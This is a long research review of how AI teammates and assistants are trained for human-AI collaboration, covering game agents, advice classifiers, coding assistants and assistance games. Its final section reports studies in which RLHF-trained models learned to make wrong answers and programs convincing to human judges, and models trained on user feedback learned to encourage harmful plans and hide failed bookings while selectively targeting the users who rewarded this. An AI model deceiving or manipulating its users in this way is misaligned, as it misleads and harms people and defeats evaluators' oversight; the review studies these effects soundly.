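In a study with 25 people, teams with the nested agent delivered the dish in 79.6% of episodes, compared with 52.0% for teams with PACE, an earlier adaptive method. The nested agent's success rate also rose over the five episodes of a round, while PACE's stayed flat. The nested agent's advantage probably comes mostly from its practice partners, since in simulation nested training raised PACE's success rate with adaptive partners from 56% to 83%, about the same as the nested agent's 82%.

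### Helping or doing the work alone

A shared score does not depend on who does the work. Suppose that, working separately for a fixed time, an agent makes eight soups and a person makes two. If the agent spends some of that time handing ingredients to the person, it makes six and the person makes three. The person gets more done, but the total falls from ten to nine, so the shared score penalizes the agent for helping.

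Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), from the same research group as NestRL, measured how much players rely on each other in *Who is Helping Whom?*. They describe every action by the facts that must hold before it and the facts it makes true. Two actions are interdependent if one player's action makes true what the other player's later action requires. For example, one cook puts an onion on the counter, and the other picks it up. The handover is constructive if it meets two conditions:

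- The object ends up in the finished product, so an onion that nobody cooks does not count.
- The object does not go back and forth, so two players cannot raise the count by passing the same onion repeatedly.

The researchers tested four agents trained with varied simulated partners. One used Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), and another used partners with hidden preferences (HSP). The other two, MEP and COLE, build their groups of partners differently. The table shows averages for teams with human players. An offer is any action that could set up a handover, such as leaving an onion on the counter.

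| Agent | Counter Circuit: score | Constructive handovers | Human offers not taken up | Forced Coordination: score | Constructive handovers | Human offers not taken up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 70% | 56.9 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 82% | 44.1 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.4 | 81% | 60.6 | 12.1 | 41% |
| FCP | 22.6 | 1.0 | 98% | 35.3 | 7.1 | 37% |

In Counter Circuit, where cooperation is optional, the agents ignored most of what people left for them. The correlation between scores and constructive handovers was 0.19 there, compared with 0.81 in Forced Coordination. Biswas and colleagues conclude that the score is a reasonable measure of cooperation only when no player can do the task alone.

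The strong correlation in Forced Coordination largely reflects the number of handovers each soup requires. A soup earns 20 points and takes three onions and a dish, each of which must be handed over. All four agents' teams made almost exactly four constructive handovers per soup. In Counter Circuit, they made fewer than one per soup.

A low count does not prove that an agent is a bad teammate. The measure tracks objects, so it probably misses when an agent steps out of a person's way or uses the other pot. In some of the "offers," people may also just have been putting an onion down to free their hands.

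In a Counter Circuit test, a scripted partner kept putting onions on the counter, and the agent only had to pick them up, cook them and serve the soup. COLE ignored 89% of these onions and MEP 76%. HSP and FCP ignored all of them and delivered no soup, so these two agents were not sacrificing cooperation for efficiency. They had probably never practised with a partner that supplied onions this way, and could not adapt to one.

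The researchers then added a reward for handovers:

r = r_task + α × r_teaming

where r_task is the ordinary score, r_teaming measures constructive handovers and α is 0.3. Over 5 million training steps, the handovers of FCP, MEP and HSP increased, while their task scores stayed about the same. This is a preliminary result from training curves, and it does not include tests with people. The added reward also pays for any handover that ends in a soup, even if the agent could have carried the onion to the pot faster.

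### When agents learn what their partner can do

To divide work well, an agent needs to know what its partner is good at. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents learn this when rewarded only for soup. Each simulated partner prepared ingredients at one speed and served at another, and the agent could not see either speed. The agent had a memory and an extra action that assigned its partner to one of the two jobs.

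After training, the researchers used a linear classifier to try to predict the partner's speeds from the agent's memory. The classifier did no better than chance at the start of an episode, but became more accurate as the agent saw more of the partner. The agent also tended to give partners the job they were faster at, even when it had not seen their speeds in training. When the researchers swapped the partner halfway through an episode for one with the opposite strengths, soup production fell and then recovered as the agent reassigned the work.

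A second agent trained with the same variety of partners but could not choose their jobs. Its memory contained much less information about their speeds, less even than the memory of an agent trained with only one partner. The "only" in the paper's title is slightly too strong, because the classifier for this agent still improved over the episode. But the comparison is good evidence that variety alone does little if the agent cannot act on what it learns.

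No people took part, and a person would not change jobs whenever an agent pressed a button. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* that agents without this kind of control over their partners can still learn to recognize skill. They varied the partners and the kitchens during training, and trained the agent to predict what the game would look like at the next step, which depends partly on what the partner is about to do.

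A classifier could predict from this agent's internal state whether a simulated partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training. The agent also adapted its play to the partner's skill. In one position, where it held an onion near two pots, it usually put the onion in the nearer pot if its partner was well trained, which is more efficient if the partner adds another. It was more likely to walk to the other pot, where its onion would complete a soup, if its partner was poorly trained.

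In tests with 73 people in two kitchens, the agent scored significantly higher than agents trained with five earlier methods, including Fictitious Co-Play. It had never trained in either kitchen, while the agents from four of those methods had trained separately in each. People also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. Its estimate of their skill only loosely matched the experience they reported, so it probably detects broad levels of ability rather than predicting what a particular person will do next.

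### The same agent at human speed

An agent may also be hard to work with simply because it is too fast. In a 2026 experiment, Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez tested this in *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task*. They took one self-play agent and changed only its speed. In the first study, it acted on every frame of the game, and 91 people played with it. In the second, it waited between actions for intervals sampled from human players, and 85 people played with it. The researchers compared these teams with 62 pairs of people and with pairs of agents:

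ratio = score of human–AI team / score of the better of the two other kinds of team

The ratio was 0.13 at full speed and 0.75 at human speed. A ratio above 1 would mean that mixed teams outperformed both all-human and all-agent teams. Even at human speed, mixed teams scored significantly lower than both.

The rise from 0.13 to 0.75 exaggerates the improvement, because slowing the agent also lowered the scores of the agent pairs in the denominator. The researchers conclude that matching the speeds did not improve the team's overall performance. It did change how the players divided the work. When the agent ran at full speed, the people did more of the pot filling, plating and delivery than the agent did. At human speed, the agent did more of the onion work, and the people did more of the plating and delivery.

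The faster agent therefore did not take over the kitchen, although a strong agent with a shared score might be expected to. This is probably because it had trained only with equally fast partners, so a slow partner left it in situations it had never encountered. Roessling and colleagues suggest training with partners of many speeds, which would test this explanation.

### Paying an agent for what a player gains

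All the agents so far were rewarded for the team's score, with at most a bonus for handovers. A designer can instead reward an agent for what its human teammate achieves. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, using *Honor of Kings*, a game in which two teams of five fight to destroy each other's base. The existing agent, Wukong, was trained to win and could easily beat strong human players, but people did not enjoy having it as a teammate. Some said it ignored them or made them feel isolated.

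The researchers asked 30 experienced players what they wanted from a game. The most popular answer was a high MVP score (a rating of individual performance), ahead of winning. Players also wanted to take part in more team fights, have more highlights (such as killing several opponents in quick succession) and collect more resources. The researchers turned these four goals into a human reward. For example, each kill or assist by the player adds 1 point, a death subtracts 1, and a highlight adds 2.

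The simplest method adds this human reward to the agent's ordinary reward for playing well. An agent trained this way improved the results of a simulated human player but won far fewer games. It followed its teammate for the whole match because being nearby helped with team fights and highlights.

Gao and colleagues argue that the agent was getting credit for things the player would have achieved anyway. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Human Gain, therefore rewards only the improvement over an estimated baseline:

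gain = G − V₀(s)

learning signal = A + α × (gain − g(s))

Here G is the human reward the player collects from a given moment on, with later rewards counting slightly less. V₀(s) is the human reward the player could expect from the same situation, s, with the original Wukong agent. A is the usual signal for the agent's own task, which measures how much better things went than expected. g(s) is the average gain among actions that help at all, and α, the weight on helping, is 2.

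Suppose a player would normally expect to collect 6 more points but collects 9 after the agent escorts them, a gain of 3. If helpful actions usually bring a gain of 2, the escort is 1 point better than usual, which adds 2 to the learning signal. If the escort slightly reduced the team's prospects (A = −1), the total is still +1, and training makes the escort more likely. If the player had collected only 7 points, the gain would be 1 and the total −3, so training would discourage the escort even though it helped the player a little.

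Training has two stages, both with a frozen model of a human player that is about as good as the top 1% of players:

1. The original agent plays with the human model, and a network learns to predict how much human reward the model will collect. This gives V₀.
2. The researchers freeze that network and train the agent with the combined signal. A second network learns g from the cases where the gain is positive. Half of the games are between agents only, so that the agent does not forget how to play well.

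*Sherpa*'s tutoring reward also subtracts a baseline, but this alone cannot change which action is best. If the player collects 9 points with an escort and 6 without, subtracting 6 from both scores still leaves a difference of 3. The simpler method also compared the player's results with an expected value, so on average the two methods should favour the same actions.

The advantage must come from something else in the training. A higher bar may reduce the noise from lucky kills that happen while the agent is nearby. The paper also describes a filter that ignores actions without a positive gain, which would change the agent's incentives, but its pseudocode applies the filter only when training the second network. The experiments show that the full method works better than simply adding the human reward, but not which part is responsible.

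### More highlights, slightly fewer wins

The 30 players, half from the top 1% and half from the top 30%, each played 20 matches with four AI teammates, without being told whether these were Wukong or the new agent. The researchers slowed both agents' reactions to match those of strong human players. Players rated their experience from 1 (terrible) to 5 (perfect).

| | Top 1%: Wukong | Top 1%: new agent | Top 30%: Wukong | Top 30%: new agent |
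|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 52.0% | 46.7% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| MVP score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.10 |
| Highlights per game | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Share of team fights joined | 46% | 58% | 41% | 59% |
| Resources collected | 5.3 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| Gaming experience | 3.06 | 4.22 | 2.40 | 4.01 |

The less skilled group achieved a higher MVP score with the new agent than the top players did with Wukong. The agent had trained only with a model of a top player, so its skill carried over to weaker players.

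The win rate fell by 4 to 5 points. The percentages are consistent with 150 games for each combination of group and agent, so the drop amounts to eight games in one group and six in the other, which could easily be chance. But the win rate was also slightly lower in 10,000 simulated games, so some loss is probably real. The players were willing to accept a lower win rate, even though each win earned them $2 on top of the $5 they got per match.

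The ratings may be somewhat inflated. Before the test, the researchers told players that their AI teammates would help them achieve their individual goals, and help is easy to notice when an agent follows a player around. Wukong was not trained to help, and may have seemed worse because players expected it to.

Designers can limit the loss of wins by having the agent help its teammate only when the agent's original network estimates that the game is going well enough. In simulation, a higher threshold for helping increased the win rate but reduced the player's individual achievements. The designer still has to choose the threshold and the goals. The survey recorded what 30 players wanted overall, so a player who cares only about winning would get a teammate that pursues highlights for them.

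## Assistants trained for the human's result in advice and coding

A teammate in a game changes the result by its own actions. An adviser changes it only when the person acts on the advice, so accuracy on cases where the person ignores the adviser is worth nothing to the team. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, trained classifiers with this in mind. (A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as loans that borrowers will or won't repay.)

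### Accept the answer or solve the case alone

For each case, the classifier recommends an answer and reports its confidence. The person either accepts the recommendation without checking it, or ignores it and solves the case alone, which takes effort. The team's payoff is

| | Right decision | Wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| Person accepts | 1 | −β |
| Person solves | 1 − λ | −β − λ |

where β is the penalty for a mistake and λ is the cost of the effort. If the recommendation is right with probability p, and the person alone is right with probability a, the expected payoffs are

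accept: (1 + β)p − β

solve: (1 + β)a − β − λ

The person should therefore accept when p is at least a − λ/(1 + β). In the main experiments, the simulated person is always right, β is 1 and λ is 0.5. Solving a case then always earns 0.5, and the person accepts any recommendation with at least 75% confidence.

Suppose two classifiers each advise on 100 cases, and their stated confidence matches how often they are right.

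| | Right on first 50 cases | Right on last 50 cases | Overall accuracy | Team's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 74% | 74% | 74% | 50 |
| Classifier B | 90% | 54% | 72% | 65 |

The person never trusts A enough to accept its answers, so they solve all 100 cases for 0.5 each. With B, the person accepts the first 50 answers, which earn 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 each, and solves the rest. B is barely better than chance on the last 50 cases, but this doesn't hurt the team because the person doesn't use those answers.

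Bansal and colleagues took classifiers already trained for accuracy and trained them further to maximize the team's expected payoff. They couldn't start from scratch because a new classifier has low confidence in every prediction, so the person would solve every case and small changes to the classifier wouldn't affect the payoff. The table shows the changes for their simplest type of classifier on two artificial datasets and four real ones.

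| Dataset | Change in accuracy | Change in the training measure | Change in actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, built to show the conflict | −16.5 points | +0.102 | +0.061 |
| Artificial, two curved clusters | −2.0 points | +0.079 | −0.006 |
| Deaths in hospital | −0.4 points | +0.066 | −0.035 |
| German loans | −1.5 points | 0 | −0.019 |
| FICO credit risk | −24.7 points | +0.013 | −0.075 |
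| Reoffending | −17.0 points | +0.015 | −0.020 |

The training measure rose on five of the six datasets, but the actual payoff fell on all four real datasets. The payoff also fell on all four with small neural networks.

The training measure is probably a large part of the problem. When the person accepts an answer, the measure replaces the actual outcome with the probability that the classifier gave to the true answer. If a classifier is 80% confident and right 80% of the time, accepting its answers actually earns an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 per case, which is better than solving. On the training measure, each right answer counts as 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 and each wrong one as 2 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.6, so accepting averages 0.36, which is worse than solving. The classifier could raise its score to 0.6 by reporting 100% confidence in the same answers. By this arithmetic the measure rewards overconfidence,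 although Bansal and colleagues describe it as rewarding well-calibrated confidence.

In the FICO result, retraining raised the score by making the classifier always unsure, so the person solved every case and the team earned 0.5 per case. The training measure had rated the original classifier at 0.487, slightly worse than no classifier, but its actual payoff was 0.575, so retraining removed useful advice.

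Bansal and colleagues also searched exhaustively for classifiers with the best actual payoff, using only two features of each case. On new cases from the four real datasets, the gain never exceeded 0.007. Their argument that the most accurate adviser may not be the best is sound, but they found no real dataset where the difference was large.

Even on the training measure, the gains shrank as the penalty for mistakes rose. In predicting hospital deaths, the gain fell from 0.066 to 0.008 when the penalty rose from 1 to 3, and to zero at 5. At that penalty, the person accepts only answers with at least 92% confidence, which leaves few cases where the classifier can help. Gains were generally larger when the person was less accurate. On the FICO data, the gain was 0.133 for a person who is right 80% of the time and 0.013 for one who is always right. The experiments used a simulated person who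 knows exactly how far to trust the classifier.

### Counting the same evidence twice

People often combine advice with their own judgement instead of choosing between them. This works well if the two draw on different evidence. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) imagine a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of sick patients and 1% of healthy ones. One flag raises a patient's chance of being sick to 6.5%, and a second, independent flag raises it to 83.1%.

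If the AI system reads the same X-ray as the doctor and always flags the same patients, its flag adds no information, so the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who treats the two flags as independent will be far too confident. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

In November 2026, the same group at MIT published a model of how this affects yes-or-no decisions, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. The person and the AI system each hold some pieces of evidence. The overlap, o, is the share of the AI system's evidence that the person already has. Trust, t, is the weight the person gives to the AI system's evidence, where 1 means full weight. A person who ignores the overlap adds up their own evidence and t times the AI system's, and is right with probability

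Φ( (H + tA) / √(2(H + t²A + 2otA)) )

where H and A measure the strength of the person's and the AI system's evidence, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The last term under the root, 2otA, is the price of double-counting.

For example, let H be 1, so that the person alone is right 76.0% of the time. With an overlap of 0.9 and full trust, the formula gives these results:

| AI system alone | Person with AI system |
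|---|---|
| 56.3% | 75.7% |
| 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 73.6% | 76.0% |
| 76.0% | 76.6% |
| 77.1% | 76.9% |

From the first row to the second, the advice becomes more accurate but the person's decisions get worse, because the person counts more evidence twice and gains little new evidence. Beyond that point, better advice improves the decisions, and in the third row they are as good as those the person makes without advice. In the last row, the AI system alone does better than the person with its advice. A person who correctly allowed for the overlap between the AI system's evidence and their own would never do worse with advice than without it.

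In general, advice can do harm only if the overlap, o, is above 1 − t/2. Above that level, it does harm whenever A is less than H × (t + 2o − 2)/t. The harm in this example is at most about one percentage point.

Of the three remedies Kong and colleagues propose, training the AI system on what people miss is the closest to a joint reward. In the second row of the table, cutting the overlap from 0.9 to 0.3 would raise the team's accuracy from 75.1% to 77.5%, although the AI system would be no more accurate. They derive this result from the model and do not train such a system.

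Another remedy is to adjust how much the person trusts the AI system. At an overlap of 0.9, a person who trusts it fully benefits only if its evidence is at least 80% as strong as their own. For a person who gives it half weight, the threshold is 60%. Too little trust can therefore protect someone who double-counts shared evidence, but it also makes them underuse good advice. *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who takes an AI system's agreement as confirmation of a wrong diagnosis. The interface could show how uncertain the system is and suggest looking for other evidence.

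The third remedy is to hide a weak AI system's advice from the human, show a better system's advice, and let a very strong system decide alone.

To test the model, Kong and colleagues used existing data from people who answered multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with help from GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. Help raised accuracy from 61.2% to 82.4%. With GPT-4o, people scored 85.1%, below the 88.4% that GPT-4o scored alone. With Llama, they scored about the same as Llama did alone.

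These people gave the advice only about 29% of the weight it deserved. With so little trust, the formula predicts harm only when the overlap is above 0.86, and the estimated overlap was 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, so double-counting was not what limited their performance. The data also rule out the assumption that people ignore overlap completely.

The researchers then simulated people who chose whichever was more likely to be right, their own answer or the advice. This raised accuracy with GPT-4o by 2.6 points but lowered it with Llama by 1.4, probably because the real people could read Llama's reasoning and notice when it was poor. Double-counting may well cause harm in fields such as radiology, where doctor and machine look at the same image, but this dataset does not demonstrate it.

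### How feedback changes the verdict on human–AI teams

The people in that study did much better with help than alone, but no better than the stronger model. This is a common pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) combined 370 results from 74 papers. On average, people with AI help beat people without it by 0.64 standard deviations, but did worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

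In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) suspected that most of these experiments gave people no chance to learn when to trust the AI system. In their reanalysis, published in October 2026, they found that the typical study had one session, no practice and about 30 tasks. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions where people learned the right answer after each task.

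The table compares teams with the better of the two parties alone, in standard deviations. A negative number means that the team did worse.

| Condition | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations, no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The AI system's explanations were associated with clearly worse results when people had no feedback. When people had feedback, the estimate for explanations is positive, but it comes from only 24 results and its interval includes zero. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can check them against the right answers.

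No study gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so other differences between the experiments could explain the pattern. The reanalysis is a good reason to doubt that human–AI teams must do worse than their better member, but it is weak evidence that feedback would fix the problem. Chatbots could make explanations easier to provide, but their answers can be wrong and are not independent feedback, as Stefan Herzog, who helped lead the study, points out in Max Planck Neuroscience's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026).

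A classifier trained for Bansal and colleagues' fixed person might suit a beginner but become a poor match as the person learns where the classifier fails. The person can also get worse. In trials with 1,222 people, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found that about ten minutes of AI help improved immediate results, but people then did worse and gave up more often without it. A reward based only on the assisted result would not reflect this loss.

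### Empowerment as a substitute for the person's goal

A designer can reward advice on a loan for matching the right answer, but a programmer's assistant usually has no such answer to match because it doesn't know what program the person wants. It may write a long block of code, get one assumption wrong and leave the person to find the error. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, 2025) avoid guessing the goal by training the assistant to increase the person's empowerment, a measure of how much the person's actions influence what happens later.

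The version they use is

empowerment = I(next token the person writes; later text | text so far)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one thing tells you about another. Suppose a programmer is about to choose between four equally likely methods, and the choice determines the rest of the program. The choice carries two bits of information about the later text. A closing bracket that anyone would type carries almost none. If the assistant writes the bracket, the person reaches the next real choice sooner.

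Computing this exactly would require knowing everything the person might write. But mutual information can never exceed the entropy of the next token, which measures how unpredictable it is:

I = H(next token | text so far) − H(next token | later text, text so far) ≤ H(next token | text so far)

A person has little influence when they write a token that is easy to predict. But a variable's name may be hard to predict and still make no difference to the program, so unpredictability is only a rough guide to which choices matter.

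The training method, Empower, needs only existing programs:

1. Cut a program at a random point.
2. Have a language model calculate the probability of the text that actually follows, one token at a time.
3. Keep the longest stretch whose total probability stays above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to write that stretch and then stop.

For example, someone has typed `for i in`, and the rest of the line is `range(n):`. If the model gives those four tokens probabilities of 98%, 97%, 95% and 93%, the product is 84%. Including the first word inside the loop, with a probability of 30%, would lower the product to 25%. With a threshold of 80%, the assistant learns to finish the line and leave the contents of the loop to the person.

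This is ordinary training on examples, with no reward for what a person goes on to achieve. Ellis and colleagues took the examples from the language model Gemma-3-27B rather than from people. They used its single attempt at each of 4,138 programming problems and kept the wrong solutions. The model that judged predictability saw only the code so far, not the problem.

### Eighteen programmers and two assistants

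Eighteen people compared a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained with Empower to the untrained model, which could suggest at most 20 tokens at a time. Each person worked on one of two Python problems for 25 minutes alone, then for 15 minutes with each assistant. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant came first.

| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
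| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Empower made 38% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them at a 31% higher rate. Fourteen of the 18 people preferred it. The reported p-value of 0.015 for that preference matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.03. The difference in relevance could easily be due to chance.

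People accepted fewer suggestions from Empower in total, about 17 each compared with 21. They also deleted less of what they accepted, but Empower's suggestions were about half as long, so there was less to delete. The clearest result is that people liked an assistant that interrupted them less.

The threshold in this test was much looser than the word "predictable" suggests. Ellis and colleagues chose it after a pilot study, and it allowed suggestions with a total probability as low as about 6%, which over a dozen tokens is an average of roughly 80% per token. An assistant that stopped only where there was a real choice about what came next might have suggested too little to be useful.

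The study reports what people accepted and preferred, but does not compare how many solved their problem with each assistant. That comparison would have been difficult because everyone had already spent 25 minutes on the same problem.

### Simulated programmers

Ellis and colleagues measured success on 554 competition problems, using a larger language model in place of the person. In each round, the simulated programmer accepted or rejected a suggestion, then added up to ten tokens of its own. These tests used a strict threshold of about 80%. The table shows the share of problems solved with Empower and with the best of the other assistants, which included untrained models and models trained to write a fixed number of tokens.

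| Assistant model | Gemma as programmer: Empower | Best alternative | Llama-3.3-70B as programmer: Empower | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower did best in all six comparisons in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, although one lead is within the margin of error. The paper's original abstract reports an average improvement of 192% over a model trained on fixed-length text, but the averages in the full results are only about 90% to 120%. Only one comparison, 28.2% against 9.7% for a single pair of models, shows an improvement near 192%. The ICML 2026 abstract omits the 192% figure.

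Acceptance rates were a poor guide to success. When Llama-3.3-70B was the programmer, it accepted 54% of the suggestions from an untrained Llama-3.1-8B that could write only ten tokens at a time, and solved 15.6% of the problems. With Empower, it accepted 32% of the suggestions and solved 28.2% of the problems. The higher acceptance rate in the human study is therefore weak evidence that people wrote better programs.

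Ellis and colleagues also report a score that counts effort. A correct program is worth

0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written)

and a wrong one is worth nothing. A correct program that took 1,000 tokens of reading and 200 of writing counts as 0.82. Empower also had the highest average on this score in every comparison.

The simulated programmers could not change code once it was in the program, so a single bad suggestion could ruin a solution. This favours an assistant that suggests only what it is sure of. A bad suggestion would do less harm to a person who could delete it. The results also don't include programmers working without an assistant, so some of Empower's advantage may come from doing less damage than the other assistants, as with the classifier that did best on paper by leaving every FICO case to the person.

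### What empowerment leaves out

The objective does not include whether the person reaches a particular goal. Suppose a programmer has chosen a method that is too slow to pass the tests. The predictable next lines continue that method, so the assistant helps finish a program that will fail. An assistant rewarded for passing the tests would have a reason to suggest a faster method. A beginner who doesn't know which method to use gets the least help with that choice, because the assistant has learned to stop there.

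Leaving out the goal also has an advantage, because an assistant that infers a goal can infer the wrong one and pursue it confidently. Ellis and colleagues set out to solve this problem. Their approach suits people who know what they want and would rather not type all of it. For someone who needs help deciding, a designer has to reward something closer to the person's actual success, as Bansal and colleagues tried to do, which requires defining success. Empowerment also measures only one person's influence, although increasing it can leave others with less.

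## When the partner's success is not what the designer wants

Rewarding an assistant for a person's success is hard when the assistant doesn't know what the person wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this situation as a game between a human and a robot. Both players receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what earns it. Researchers now usually call this an assistance game.

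### A reward that only the human knows

Formally, an assistance game consists of:

- a set of states that the world can be in
- a set of actions for the human and another for the robot
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
- a parameter θ, which describes what the human wants, never changes, and is visible only to the human
- a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, both actions and θ, and which both players receive
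- starting probabilities for the state and θ, which both players know
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

Both players see the state and each other's actions. Together they try to maximize

expected sum over steps t of γ^t × R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

This formula contains no separate reward for learning. The robot gets more reward when it has a better idea of θ, so it has a reason to watch the human or ask questions. The human has a reason to teach because the robot's mistakes lower the reward for both.

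In one of the paper's examples, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ. The human makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, the human slightly prefers staples.

| Human makes | Worth | Robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

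A human working alone would make two staples. With the robot watching, it is better to make one of each, which lowers the value of the human's own output by 0.02 but raises the value of the robot's by about 4. The same is true for any θ between 41/92 (about 0.45) and 0.5, because 51 is then more than 92 × (1 − θ). So when a robot expects people to act as though they were alone, they have a reason to act differently.

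The robot can also go wrong by trusting the human's choices too much. Suppose the human strongly prefers staples (θ = 0.1) but makes two paperclips by mistake. A robot that treats every choice as deliberate will make 90 paperclips, worth only 9. If it had ignored the choice and made 50 of each, they would have been worth 50.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this kind of error in a simulated navigation task by varying how competent the robot assumed the human to be. The robot did best when it assumed an intermediate level of competence. It learned nothing from the human when it expected random behaviour. It also learned little when it expected perfect behaviour, because many different goals lead to the same perfect route.

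The human needs a model of the robot too. In the version of the game in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the players take turns, and the human's best action generally depends on what the robot currently believes. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for both players to learn nearly optimal policies over repeated rounds, but real people may not learn in the way these methods prescribe.

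### Building a house from a hidden blueprint

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only with about 20 possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with more than 10^400 possible goals. In its game, a person and an assistant build a house together in a simplified version of *Minecraft*. The person sees a transparent blueprint of the house, but the assistant does not. Both gain 1 point when either of them correctly places or removes a block, and both lose 1 point when either does so incorrectly.

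A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed at this because almost everything the assistant built early in training was wrong, so it learned to build little or nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might prevent the person from acting in order to place the blocks itself. Under the shared reward, it gains nothing by taking over work that the person would have done equally well.

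Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, learns to predict the blueprint and the person's next action, then uses tree search to plan with those predictions. Training it therefore requires a simulated person. The researchers tried several kinds and compared how much of a house each one built alone to how much real people built.

| Builder | Built after 5 minutes | Built after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained to earn points | 96–97% | 100% |
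| Model trained to imitate people | 17% | 71% |
| The same model with planning added | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | 42% | 95% |

The models trained to earn points were much faster than people and produced the worst assistants. The imitation model with planning came closest to human speed, and models of this kind produced the best assistants. The imitation model learned from recordings of only five people and 18 games.

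In a test, 16 people each practised building a house, then built it again alone and with each of three assistants. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human and 1.7 for a model trained to imitate a human assistant. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that when they removed one or two wrong blocks, the assistant removed others like them. The researchers did not test an assistant trained on people's ratings, as most chatbots are, because they found this method hard to apply to single moves in *Minecraft*.

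The researchers chose the houses, so success was clearly defined, and a program could compare the building with the blueprint. Most requests to a language model have no equivalent of a blueprint, so developers often use people's judgements of the response instead.

### Approval in place of success

People's approval is easy to collect, but people can approve of a wrong answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using automatic substitutes for human judgement as the reward. Models trained on people's evaluations or preferences scored the answers, and programs were rewarded for passing the two simplest tests. Afterwards, 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

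| Task | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong responses accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judge trained for the task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, judge trained on general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved more responses, but the responses were barely more correct. The deceptive prover in the earlier games earned its reward by making wrong answers convincing, but here the researchers had not asked for deception.

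*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later investigation published in ICLR Blogposts, found serious problems with the passage experiments. The training software had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The automatic judge did not receive the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. In the one setting that the investigators repeated, using full passages, a newer model and some other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

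They did not repeat the tests with people, so we don't know whether the remaining wrong answers would still have become more convincing. They also don't dispute that rewarding approval can create an incentive to mislead. The passage figures are best read as showing what happens when the judge cannot tell whether an answer is true. The programming result has fewer problems, although the software had cut off about a third of the task descriptions.

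User feedback is also risky because a model can learn about the person rating it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The models learned to encourage harmful plans in therapy-like conversations and to hide failed bookings. In the therapy setting, the model learned to give harmful encouragement even when only 2% of users would reward it. It behaved appropriately with almost everyone else, so an average over all users would hardly have revealed the problem.

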